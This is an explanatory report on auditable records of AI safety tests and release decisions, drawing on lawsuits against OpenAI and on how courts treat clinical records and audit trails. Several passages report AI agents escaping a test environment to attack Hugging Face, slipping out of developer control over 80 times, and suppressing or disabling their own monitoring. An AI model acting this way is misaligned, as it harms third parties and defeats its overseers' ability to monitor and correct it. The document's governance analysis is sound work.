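# Auditable records of AI safety evaluations and deployment decisions

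## What an auditable record is and who relies on it

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities, then decide whether to release, restrict or withhold them. An auditable record consists of documents and data, made during this work, that an outsider can later use to check what the developer tested, what it found and how it made its decision. The outsider may be an auditor, a government agency or a court. The check often comes a year or more after release, when some of the people involved have left and newer models have replaced the one being checked.

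A lawsuit over GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, illustrates the problem. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that Alice Carrier died in July 2025, aged 24, and that her mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, claiming that the chatbot had encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and launched the model after cutting months of safety tests to a week.

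These are a plaintiff's allegations, not findings. To settle them, a court would need to know when each test began and ended, which version of the model the testers used, what the safety team advised and to whom, and who ordered the launch. People at OpenAI knew those things in May 2024. Outsiders are guessing at much of it, and they admit this. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit against OpenAI, alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Florida's lawyers vouch from their own knowledge only for OpenAI's public statements. They plead everything else "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but do not know it first-hand.

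### From training to release

The relevant US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model starts as a huge array of numbers, which the developer's computers adjust over weeks or months as they process text, images and code. Further rounds of training reward some answers over others, until the model follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Throughout training, the developer saves many versions of the model, called checkpoints, which can differ a good deal in what they can do.

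A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards hold. To find out what a model can do, testers might have it try to break into a practice computer network and count how often it succeeds. They may first remove its training to refuse, because a model that declines to try would look harmless. To find out what it will do, they give it a chance to cheat or evade oversight and see whether it does. To test the safeguards, they try to get past the filters the developer intends to use to keep the public from accessing the dangerous ability. Small choices in the set-up, such as the checkpoint, the number of attempts, the tools available and the time allowed, can change all of these results.

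The developer then reads the results against its safety framework, its own written rules on which test results require which safeguards. (US state laws call this document a "frontier AI framework".) Its central element is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Suppose a developer has promised not to release, without special filters and monitoring, any model that would give "substantial help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Its testers put a hundred laboratory questions to the model, which gets 62 right, where practising virologists average 55. One member of staff may think the model has crossed the threshold, since it beats the experts. Another may answer that questions on paper are easier than work at a bench, where a novice would still fail. Both views are reasonable given the score, so somebody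 has to judge, and outsiders will want to examine that judgement if the model later does harm.

Vague commitments are harder to audit. A new Illinois law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and undergo yearly audits of whether they followed them. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary on the law from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that several published frameworks contain promises no auditor can meaningfully check, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer would meet that commitment even if it never consulted an expert.

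The deployment decision comes last, and may be to release the model, use it internally, restrict it, delay it or withhold it. Internal use is included because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that let a model act on its own over many steps, were running on experimental OpenAI models in a test environment. They reached the public internet and, according to California, spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, would have auditors examine internal deployment as well as public products.

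The steps do not always run in this order. A developer may start using a model internally before tests are finished, or test one checkpoint and ship a later one. It may also change the safeguards after release, which reopens the decision.

### Evaluation records and decision records

This process produces two records. The evaluation record contains everything another team needs to check or repeat a safety evaluation. The decision record documents the evidence that decision-makers saw when they made a deployment decision, the rule they applied, the objections, the conditions and who was responsible.

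In the virology example, a second team could use the questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme in the evaluation record to mark the answers again and see whether it also gets 62. The decision record would hold the two colleagues' arguments, the name of whoever chose between them, and the reasons for the choice. A developer can keep one of these records well and the other badly. The evaluation record is relevant to the GPT-4o suit's claim about a single week of testing, and the decision record to its claim that Altman overruled his staff.

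In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them, which would amount to something close to a decision record. They draw the lesson from nuclear power, particularly from research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Safety problems persisted there despite formal compliance because the system of governance encouraged people to overlook what the researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge", so a file can omit a crucial objection even when every form is complete.

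Both records differ from a system card, which is the summary of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that its developer publishes, usually at release. System cards are useful to the public and to buyers, but the developer chooses what goes into them and has legitimate reasons to leave out trade secrets and dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues observe that readers can rarely learn the precise conditions of a test from public information, or tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor who holds the evaluation record can check the system card against it, but cannot use the system card to check the record.

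Operating logs record users' messages, the model's replies and the steps an agent took once people were using the system. They matter a great deal after someone is harmed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) covers a December 2026 order by Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, that put most of ChatGPT's conversations with Jesse Van Rootselaar on the public court file. Van Rootselaar had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. A court can learn from those conversations what the user and the chatbot wrote, but not which tests OpenAI ran before release or who judged the results good enough.

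The Tumbler Ridge litigation also involves a disputed decision, though not one to release a model. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), some plaintiffs allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public relations overrode its safety team's advice to refer the user's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes their version of how it decided, and readers of the chat logs will not be able to tell who is right.

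### Who uses the records

The developer's own staff need the records more often than anyone else. They want to know what the company tested last time, what it promised, and whether it followed its own process. In Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that the company had launched test versions of ChatGPT in India, through its partner Microsoft, without initial approval from OpenAI's safety staff or board. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she thought the lapse mattered even if the version was safe, because people needed to know that the company followed its safety processes reliably. She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two of its safety teams. A company that disbands a team tends to lose whatever knowledge its members did not write down.

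An auditor checks whether the developer's claims are true and whether it followed its own rules. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance that an audit might provide. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. Higher levels require more non-public material, which can include governance records and interviews with staff. Records and interviews work best together because the auditor can compare what a manager remembers with what the manager wrote at the time.

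A regulator asks whether the developer broke the law and how far the problem extends. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to it (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

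In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson objects that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the state. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can publish a long report on one incident and still leave a regulator without a file on each of the other eighty.

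A court asks what the developer knew, when it knew it, and whether a reasonable developer would have acted the same way. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care even though many tugs lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By that reasoning, an AI company cannot fully defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do, or perhaps even that it followed its own framework. The court will want to see which risks the developer recognised and which precautions it considered and rejected, and a good decision record includes both.

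These readers' interests conflict to some extent. Staff write most frankly when they do not expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read the record, and a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to write less.

### Five tests of a good record

These readers can do little with a record they have no reason to trust. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong: whether the record dates from the time of the events it describes, whether it is complete, whether each entry can be traced to a person, whether it is unaltered, and whether those entitled to see it can read it.

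A contemporaneous record is made at or near the time of an event by someone who knew of it. For example, a tester saves the results on the evening a run ends, before anyone has decided about release. A memo the same tester writes after the lawsuit may be honest, but by then the tester knows how things turned out. The Carrier complaint includes evidence of this later kind, an employee's remark that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the launch was safe.

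If a model was tested forty times, a complete record lists all forty runs, including the nine that failed or that someone stopped early. Without those nine, a reader cannot tell whether the good results reflect a safe model or a favorable selection of runs. A complete record also includes messages, because people often make the real decision in a chat and fill in the form afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) describes OpenAI's allegation that xAI, Musk's AI company, directed its employees to use messaging tools that delete conversations automatically. This is one litigant's accusation in a dispute about competition, but automatic deletion would damage the record of a safety decision in the same way.

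Attribution means that an approval gives the name and job of the manager who granted it, rather than only "Safety: OK". A deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, suggests why a name matters. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board's pre-release review. A dated note from a named lawyer would prove such a clearance. Without one, a court has to weigh one executive's memory of what another told her.

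In an unaltered record, a tester who corrects a score from 14 to 41 leaves the old figure visible beside the new one, with a date and a name. Software can do this through an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, viewed or changed a record, and when. A tamper-evident system goes further by letting a reader detect later alterations, though it cannot prevent them. With AI, the software itself might also tamper with the record. According to the Associated Press, California's attorney general drew attention to OpenAI's own October 2026 report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a model can access the log of its own test, the log is much weaker evidence.

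An auditor with permission should still be able to read and understand the record of a biology test three years later, even if the public cannot open it. Obsolete file formats and unexplained abbreviations can make a record as unreadable as redaction can. Deciding who may see what is harder. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Judge Corley allowed only narrow redactions, for working instructions on making explosives or other weapons and for one person's name. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read highly sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

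A record can pass all five tests and still describe a terrible decision. If a developer kept a flawless record of a reckless launch, that record would be the best evidence against the developer.

### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Doctors have worked under this kind of scrutiny for much longer. A radiologist may judge a faint shadow on a screening X-ray to be harmless and send the patient home. If the patient has cancer two years later, other doctors go back to the same image, and the doubtful shadow looks obvious to them because they know where to look. They can use the original image and notes to judge what a competent radiologist could have seen on the day. The staff who decided that 62 right answers did not cross the threshold would be in much the same position as the radiologist after a disaster.

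Other industries are closer to AI in some respects. Kierans and colleagues use nuclear energy to think about rare catastrophes, and aviation software as a model of engineering discipline, because its developers must document and trace their work throughout a program's life. They also use cybersecurity and healthcare, focusing in healthcare mainly on who is liable when an AI system contributes to a clinician's decision. Aviation may well be the better guide for the evaluation record. Medicine is more useful for the decision record, because courts and auditors have long had to assess uncertain professional judgements after harm, largely from what the professional wrote down. The comparison with medicine is limited because a single AI release can reach millions of people, rather than one patient at a time, and because the model, unlike an X-ray, may have been changed or retired by the time anyone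 asks to examine it.

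## How courts weigh clinical records

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward types at 22:40 that a patient's abdomen has gone hard and that she has phoned the surgeon. The patient dies and his family sues. Two years later, the hospital wants to show the jury her note to prove that she raised the alarm in time. In a US court, the family's lawyer can object that the note is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what it asserts. Courts are wary of hearsay because a lawyer cannot cross-examine a note to find out whether the clock was right, or whether the nurse reached the surgeon or only his voicemail.

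### The business-records exception

Lawyers get most clinical notes past the hearsay objection with the business-records exception. Its best-known version is Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), which applies in US federal courts. Most malpractice suits take place in state courts, which have similar rules.

A textbook chapter, *§ 33.10 Business Records*, lists the federal conditions for admitting a business record as evidence. The record must concern an act, event, condition, opinion or diagnosis. Someone must have made it at or near the time, from their own knowledge or from what a person with knowledge told them. The organisation must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The person in charge of the records, or another qualified witness, must confirm all this in testimony or in a written certificate. A judge can still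 exclude a record that meets these conditions if its source or method of preparation suggests that it is untrustworthy.

The nurse's note easily meets the rule's requirements. She felt the abdomen and made the call herself, she typed the entry within minutes, and nurses on that ward write such notes for every patient. A records manager can certify that the note meets the remaining requirements. Because the rule covers opinions as well as facts, a court can also admit the surgeon's own entry, "probably constipation, review in the morning". This would matter for an AI developer's decision record, which consists largely of opinions about risk.

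A note can also contain somebody else's words, which need their own justification to be admitted. If the nurse wrote "wife says he has been vomiting since noon", the wife had no professional duty to report accurately, but her words can still be admitted under a separate exception for statements made to obtain a diagnosis or treatment. New York courts apply a related limit to accounts of accidents. Lewis Brisbois' *NY Appellate Court Clarifies Hearsay Standards For Admission of Accident-Related Entries* explains that the state's highest court ruled in 1955 that such an account is admissible as a business record only if it is "germane to diagnosis or treatment", and that an appellate court returned to the test in July 2025 because judges and lawyers had struggled to apply it. A doctor treating a broken hip needs to know that the patient fell three metres from a ladder, but probably not that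 the patient's employer had failed to secure it.

All of this decides only whether the jury sees the note. The jury may still disbelieve it.

### A report written after the accident

On the night of 25 December 1940, a train struck a couple at a road crossing in Massachusetts, killing the wife. The husband sued the railroad. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a signed statement at one of the railroad's freight offices. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), an assistant superintendent of the railroad and a representative of the state's public utilities commission interviewed him. The commission's representative took only a minor part, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Hoffman v. Palmer* (on vLex). The engineer died before the trial, so the railroad tried to introduce his statement in its defence and offered to prove that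 it took such statements in the regular course of its business.

The Supreme Court kept the statement out because the railroad's business was running trains, and it needed the engineer's account mainly for lawsuits. Casebriefs' *Palmer v. Hoffman* gives the rule that law students take from the case: the exception does not cover accident reports prepared for litigation, even if a company prepares them by a routine, systematic process. Otherwise any company could create evidence for itself by routinely writing down its side of the story.

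The statement was excluded because of its purpose. Two days is not very long, and the delay alone would not have kept it out. If the nurse in the example writes a memo for the hospital's lawyer a week after the death, it will be much harder to have admitted as evidence than her 22:40 entry, even if the wording is identical. Documents with more than one purpose are harder to judge. A ward may write up every unexpected death both to prevent the next one and to prepare for a claim, and a judge then has to decide which purpose dominated.

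*Palmer* restricts a company that wants to use its own report as evidence. An opponent can usually offer damaging parts of the same report under a different rule, which allows a party's own statements to be used against it. A privilege can prevent this, as it often does for hospitals' internal quality reviews. Without one, a report written after the harm may hurt the company in court and do little to help it. When an AI developer offers its own records, a test log its engineers used to decide about a release has a better chance of being admitted than an account the company commissioned after an incident.

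### Notes against memory

English civil courts admit hearsay freely, so judges mainly have to decide how much weight to give a clinical note. In *Synclair v East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015), the Court of Appeal said that medical records are ordinarily reliable. Lord Justice Tomlinson added that a judge must still decide whether a particular record is reliable, even if it appears to date from the time of the events. He was more doubtful about documents whose writers had poorly understood the matter or had a motive to slant their account.

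The usual reasons for preferring a clinical note to the clinician's later testimony are sensible. She wrote the note before anyone knew the outcome, and colleagues would rely on it to treat the patient, so an error could have done harm within hours. By the time of the trial, she has cared for several thousand other patients and often remembers nothing about this one.

The patient's memory is a different case, because the patient may have had only one conversation of that kind in a lifetime, but courts still tend to favour the chart. In *Wong v Kaley* (2025), a ruling by the Supreme Court, New York County, the hospital's records stated that doctors had advised Jessica Wong to consider radiation therapy for a meningioma, a tumour in the lining of the brain. She and her husband did not recall this advice and asked for data that might show whether someone had changed the chart. The judge, John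 Kelley, held that failing to remember something in the record was not enough reason to order disclosure of the data at that stage.

Judges are more sceptical of an entry when its author did not see the event, when it dates from after the complaint, or when the chart contradicts itself. In Sean Banker's lawsuit against a group of New York doctors and hospitals, a scan report in his chart described the patient as a woman. Either someone had filed another person's scan in his chart or someone had written the report carelessly, and either mistake is a reason to trust the rest of the file less.

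### "Not documented, not done"

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7), a missing entry in a record can be evidence that an event did not happen, provided that the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind. This evidence is not conclusive, so the law is less strict than the maxim taught in nursing and medical schools that if you did not write it down, you did not do it. A doctor may respond with testimony about what she did, or about what she always does.

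*Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), a decision of the Supreme Court, Monroe County, is a good test of the saying. Cynthia Gilbert came to the hospital in November 2013 with severe abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting, and a history of bowel obstructions. After five or six hours the hospital sent her home with a diagnosis of constipation. She collapsed and died the next day, and an autopsy found that her intestine had twisted and perforated. Her estate claimed that no medical doctor had seen or evaluated her. The records the hospital handed over did not show whether the attending physician had ever reviewed her chart or plan of care.

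The judge, Daniel Doyle, ordered the hospital to produce the chart's audit trail because he treated the missing entry as an open question. Had the saying been law, the missing entry would have been proof enough for the estate. He accepted the hospital's point that the log would not cover anything the physician did away from the computer, such as standing at the bedside. But the log could still show whether the physician had opened the chart, and the estate's lawyer could question him about that.

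Research on the accuracy of notes supports the judge's caution. *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared doctors' notes from 105 visits with recordings secretly made by actors posing as patients. There were 636 errors, and 90% of the notes contained at least one. Doctors had left out a finding in 455 instances and charted something that did not take place in the other 181. On those figures, an omission is a poor guide to whether the doctor did the work, and an entry is not entirely reliable either.

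Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) examined the second kind of error more closely in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*. Observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters and made audio recordings. The trainees typically documented questions about 14 body systems, such as the heart or the digestion, and the researchers could typically confirm five from the recordings. Overall, the researchers could confirm 38.5% of the systems that the trainees claimed to have asked about and 53.2% of those they claimed to have examined. Nine trainees are a small group. Doctors can also notice things without speaking, so not all of the unconfirmed entries were invented. Some of the gap probably comes from software that fills in a normal examination with one click.

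Patients also report mistakes in their clinical notes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of patients in three US health systems. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one of their notes in the previous year, about 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those who did called it serious. The study measured what patients believed and had no recordings to check their reports against.

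The share of lawsuits that involve bad records is harder to estimate. *Electronic Health Record-Related Events in Medical Malpractice Claims* (Graber, Siegal and colleagues, 2019) reports 248 cases involving health information technology among those a large malpractice insurer coded in 2012 and 2013, less than 1% of the total. That figure covers problems with electronic systems and how staff used them, so it leaves out ordinary notes that contained too little detail. Claims data also can't show how many equally bad records never led to a claim.

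### Late entries

People can legitimately add things they remember after closing the chart. Under the US Medicare programme's guidance to its reviewers, the entry must be clearly labelled as a correction or late addition, carry the date and author, and leave the original text legible. Our nurse might write: "Late entry, 3 March, 09:15, for 2 March, about 22:40. Surgeon said he would come within the hour. Not charted at the time because of an emergency in the next bed." On paper, she would correct a wrong word by drawing a single line through it and adding her initials.

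An honest late entry is still weaker evidence than a prompt one because it wasn't written at the time of the event. The more that has gone wrong in between, the more it resembles the engineer's statement in *Palmer*. But a reader can see that it is late and discount it. The reader can't do this if the nurse, after the patient's death, opens the note from 2 March, types in the surgeon's promise, and leaves the old date at the top, which is improper because it hides the delay.

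A document examiner might detect a late change to a paper record from the ink, and an audit trail can reveal one in an electronic record. If a note is dated 2 March but the log shows an edit on 19 March, the discrepancy needs explaining. According to a health-law handbook that the judge in *Gilbert* quoted, the trail also shows where staff opened a patient's file, and may show how long they kept it open. Federal and New York law require hospitals with electronic records to keep such a trail.

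Robert Peck's malpractice suit against Susie Chung, a New York doctor, involved a dispute of this kind. According to *Peck v Chung* (2026), another ruling by Judge Kelley, Chung testified that she had made "no changes of substance" to Peck's records and had corrected only typing errors and dates. Peck's expert compared two logs from the same software. The log for the whole chart listed two new diagnoses and 153 updates between 1 and 16 June 2023, but the log for individual notes did not show those changes. A lawyer can use the comparison to ask precise questions about that fortnight, but it does not prove Chung wrong, since a system may log one corrected date as several updates.

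The handbook also states that nobody can erase or escape an audit trail. Later New York cases cast doubt on that, but the patients first had to obtain the trails.

### New York's disagreement over access

In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court. Appeals go to the Appellate Division, which has four regional departments. Judges in different parts of the state have disagreed about what a patient must show before a hospital has to hand over its audit trail.

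*Gilbert* required little justification for disclosure. The hospital argued that the estate was on a fishing expedition and had not even claimed that the chart was false. Doyle replied that the estate wanted a specific document, which the law required the hospital to have, for a specific purpose. He relied on an earlier federal case, which held that data about a document are relevant when someone questions its authenticity or when it matters who received what information and when. The estate needed to show only the second. Doyle gave the hospital 30 days to produce the document.

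The leading appellate case took much longer. Jose Vargas had foot surgery at Wyckoff Heights Medical Center in Brooklyn on 1 May 2012 and developed swelling, infection and gangrene. Surgeons eventually amputated his leg from the knee down. He alleged that staff had failed to treat the complications in time. According to Trial News, a publication for plaintiffs' lawyers, he requested the audit trail in June 2014. His request covered only 17 days, but the hospital called it overbroad and irrelevant.

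In 2015, a trial judge refused to order the hospital to produce the audit trail, ruling that the plaintiff had not shown why he needed it. He tried again, with evidence that the hospital had withheld part of his file while telling his lawyer that the file was complete. The hospital then produced more than 1,400 pages and argued that he now had everything. The judge refused again. In March 2019, nearly five years after the first request, the Appellate Division, Second Department, reversed her in *Vargas v. Lee* and ordered the hospital to produce the trail.

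New York Appellate Digest's *Audit Trail, i.e., Metadata Showing Who Accessed Plaintiff's Medical Records* quotes the appellate judges' two reasons. The trail was likely to contain information bearing directly on the care Vargas received after surgery, and it would help his lawyers find out whether the records they had been given were complete and unaltered. The later disagreement is about whether the first reason is enough by itself. Every audit trail contains something about a patient's care, so if that is enough, almost anyone who sues a hospital can get one. Requiring some sign that the chart is incomplete or false as well would leave many patients without the trail.

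Judges in Manhattan, which belongs to a different appellate department, chose the stricter reading. In *Punter v New York City Health & Hosps. Corp* (2019), Judge George Silver of the Supreme Court, New York County, had refused Iesha Punter an audit trail, partly by relying on the trial ruling in *Vargas* that the appellate court had just overturned. When she pointed this out, he conceded that he had been wrong to rely on it but refused her again. He reasoned that Vargas had shown that his hospital withheld records, whereas Punter had not alleged that anyone had lost or altered hers. The appellate court above him agreed in 2021. According to Kelley's later rulings, it held that *Vargas* had merely applied settled principles and changed nothing.

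Kelley's 2025 rulings apply the test from *Punter*. A patient must show "beyond mere conjecture" that the audit trail holds relevant information unavailable from other sources, including the chart and sworn testimony. To get the trail before trying those sources, the patient must make a good-faith showing that pages are clearly missing or that someone altered the record. Jessica Wong could offer only her memory, so Kelley gave her lawyers three hours to question a witness who understood the hospital's record system. She could ask for the trail again if the answers did not resolve the matter.

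The patient in *Peck v Chung* (2025), which Kelley decided on the same day as *Wong*, had much more evidence to support his request for the audit trail. Peck had obtained one copy of his chart before suing and another afterwards, and his lawyer said that the later copy lacked at least three office visits that were in the earlier one. The night before Peck's deposition, Chung's lawyer sent a note from August 2020 that Peck's side had never received and that, unlike the others, had no electronic signature. Kelley still refused to order the trail, because witnesses might be able to explain the discrepancies, and offered Peck the same three-hour deposition. Nine days later he reversed that decision and ordered the trail produced, and Peck agreed to pay the reasonable costs.

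In December 2025 Kelley applied the same test in *Banker v Scherl*, and the patient won. Banker and his co-plaintiff alleged that the chart was missing consultations, included entries for events that had not happened, and showed changes dated after the notes were marked final. They also said that one of the defendants' former lawyers had acknowledged, in front of the court clerk, that changes were still being made. The defendants said their records contradicted these allegations. Kelley thought the examples were specific enough and added that the audit trail would help both sides, since it might equally show that nobody had tampered with the records.

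The stricter approach helps only patients whose hospitals altered the chart clumsily. Someone who rewrites a note carefully leaves no gap or contradictory date, so the patient has nothing to show the judge and never gets the log that would expose the change. There is good reason to limit the burden of production, since a trail may run to hundreds of pages of codes, most of them irrelevant, and a short deposition is often cheaper. *Vargas* suggests a better way to limit it, which is to request only the entries from a short period around the disputed events.

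The test also assumes that witnesses know how the system works. In *Harms v Lewis* (2026), a decision of the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, representatives of two healthcare organisations had sworn, in effect, that the audit trails for a patient who died were no longer available. The courts accepted this and turned down his widow's first request. When her lawyers questioned the representatives in person, the representatives contradicted central parts of their statements and turned out not to fully understand their employers' retention policies. The appellate court upheld an order for the trails, the retention policies and better-informed witnesses. That court requires a patient to raise "legitimate questions" about whether someone has withheld or altered part of the record, a standard that sounds somewhat easier to meet than the Manhattan test.

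Even after winning, Peck did not get a usable audit trail. Chung's lawyers produced three files as PDFs. One was 192 pages of what looked like computer code, and the other two were missing many timestamps. Peck's expert called this deliberate manipulation or mishandling. A paralegal at the defence firm said she had converted all three files because she had no program that could open one of the originals, and that she had changed nothing. Kelley made no finding of tampering, but in his 2026 ruling he ordered the lawyers to forward the files exactly as they had received them.

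The gaps remained because the full data belonged to CureMD, the company that supplied Chung's software. Her licence gave her rights over the health information she typed in, but not over the files the system generated. The court had to subpoena CureMD separately, at Peck's expense, for the exact time of each action, the identity of each user and the history of every revision. An AI developer that runs its safety tests on a contractor's platform could be in the same position unless its contract gives it the logs in a format that others can open.

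### When a record is missing or altered

A court can respond to a lost or doctored record in several ways. The mildest is an adverse inference. If a party fails to produce a document it should have kept, the judge tells the jurors that they may, but need not, conclude that the document would have hurt that party. A judge can also impose sanctions, such as making the party pay costs, barring some of its evidence or, at the extreme, striking out its defence. Federal courts apply a separate rule to lost electronic evidence.

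Courts rarely impose severe sanctions. In her first motion, the widow in *Harms* asked the judge to strike out the whole defence, and failed partly because she had not shown wilful or bad-faith conduct. In *Howira v. New York City Health and Hospital Corporation*, a May 2026 appellate decision reported by FindLaw, the court refused to sanction a hospital whose radiology department could produce only the table of contents of its policy manual. The manual was not central to the case or so obviously relevant that a party would be expected to preserve it, and witnesses could probably describe the parts that mattered. The hospital also avoided sanctions over its audit trails because it had produced what it apparently had, with a sworn statement that explained how staff had collected the data and said nothing was left out.

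A missing record can defeat a patient's case even if no one acted in bad faith. Florida's Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987). A woman had sterilisation surgery at a public hospital in Miami. She later became pregnant outside the womb, and the pregnancy ruptured and nearly killed her. She claimed that the surgeon had been negligent, but the hospital could not produce the operative report, which is the surgeon's account of the operation. Without it, an expert witness had little basis for saying what had gone wrong. Patients ordinarily have to prove negligence, so the hospital would have benefited from the report's absence.

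Under *Valcin*, the patient must first persuade the judge that the missing record hinders her from making out a basic case. If she succeeds, the law presumes that the surgeon was negligent, and the hospital has to prove that he was not. This goes much further than an adverse inference, because the hospital loses if the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced, whereas normally the patient would.

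The court rejected a weaker presumption, one that disappears as soon as the hospital offers some evidence of careful surgery, because the patient would then have the burden of proof again and still have no report. It also rejected the lower court's harsher rule, under which a hospital that had deliberately got rid of a record would have been negligent as a matter of law, with no chance to prove otherwise. The justices thought that even such a hospital must be allowed to defend itself.

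*Valcin* depends on the hospital's duty to make and keep an operative report. Someone suing an AI developer over missing test results would have to establish a comparable duty before asking for the same treatment. A hospital without the report can still overcome the presumption through testimony from the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses, if any of them remember the operation years later, or through a pathologist's finding that the removed tissue came from the right place.

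## How screening decisions are re-examined after harm

When a hospital loses an operative report, a court has to reconstruct the operation from people's memories. Cancer screening often leaves better evidence, because experts can look years later at the same slide or X-ray image the screener saw, if the laboratory has kept it.

Screening also resembles a safety evaluation more closely than most of medicine does. A screener examines cells from a woman who feels well and decides whether she needs more tests. Some errors occur however carefully people work, and many are never discovered. A repeat test usually clears a healthy woman who was recalled, but a missed early abnormality may disappear without treatment, and then nobody learns of the mistake. Likewise, an AI developer learns that its tests missed a dangerous ability only if someone later uses or uncovers it, and may never learn that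 a model it withheld was harmless. However, screening programmes have estimates of their error rates, and few safety evaluations do.

### What a missed case proves

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags. A false negative is a negative result for someone who has the disease. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease, using a test with 80% sensitivity. It finds 400 of the 500 and gives the other 100 false negatives, even if every screener works carefully.

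Now suppose the laboratory is badly run, and carelessness adds another 20 misses. Of the 120 people with false negatives, one in six is a victim of negligence. Neither their illness nor their original "negative" report distinguishes them from the other 100. Someone has to re-examine the slides to have any chance of telling the two groups apart.

Screeners who are told to be more suspicious will also flag more healthy people. In this example 99,500 people are healthy, so flagging an extra 1% of them would put 995 people through needless tests and worry.

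*Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) was an English Court of Appeal case about cervical smears. The experts on both sides agreed that even the best laboratories report some false negatives. National standards published in 1996 set an expected detection rate of 85–95% for abnormal smears.

Some false negatives in cervical screening arise when the sample is taken. If the abnormal cells lie too high in the cervical canal for the instrument to reach, re-examining the slide will not find them. Similarly, people testing an AI model may ask questions that don't draw out a dangerous ability, or they may misread answers that do show it. A later reviewer who has only the answers can catch the misreading but will often overlook the poor choice of questions.

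### The Kent smears

Sandra Penney, Lesley Cannon and Helen Palmer had four cervical smears between them from 1989 to 1992, and screeners at a hospital laboratory in Kent reported all four as negative. Each woman later developed adenocarcinoma, a gland-cell cancer that is harder to detect by smear than the more common type, and had surgery that included a hysterectomy. At the trial in January 1999, the judge had the slides and the screeners' reports, but none of the screeners gave evidence and he heard almost nothing about how the hospital had trained them.

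Both sides agreed that he should apply the standard of a reasonably competent screener exercising reasonable care at the time of the screening. He had to ignore later advances in practice. In deciding what care the screeners owed, he also had to ignore that the women had developed cancer.

The Court of Appeal set out three questions for each slide: what the slide showed, whether a screener exercising reasonable care at the time could have failed to see that, and whether a reasonably competent screener who did see it could have treated the slide as negative.

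English law usually protects professionals whose conduct a responsible body of their peers would accept. The court held that this protection does not apply to the first question, which is what the slide shows. If eminent pathologists disagree about that, the judge has to decide which of them is probably right. Peer opinion counts on the other two questions, although a judge can reject an opinion that has no logical basis.

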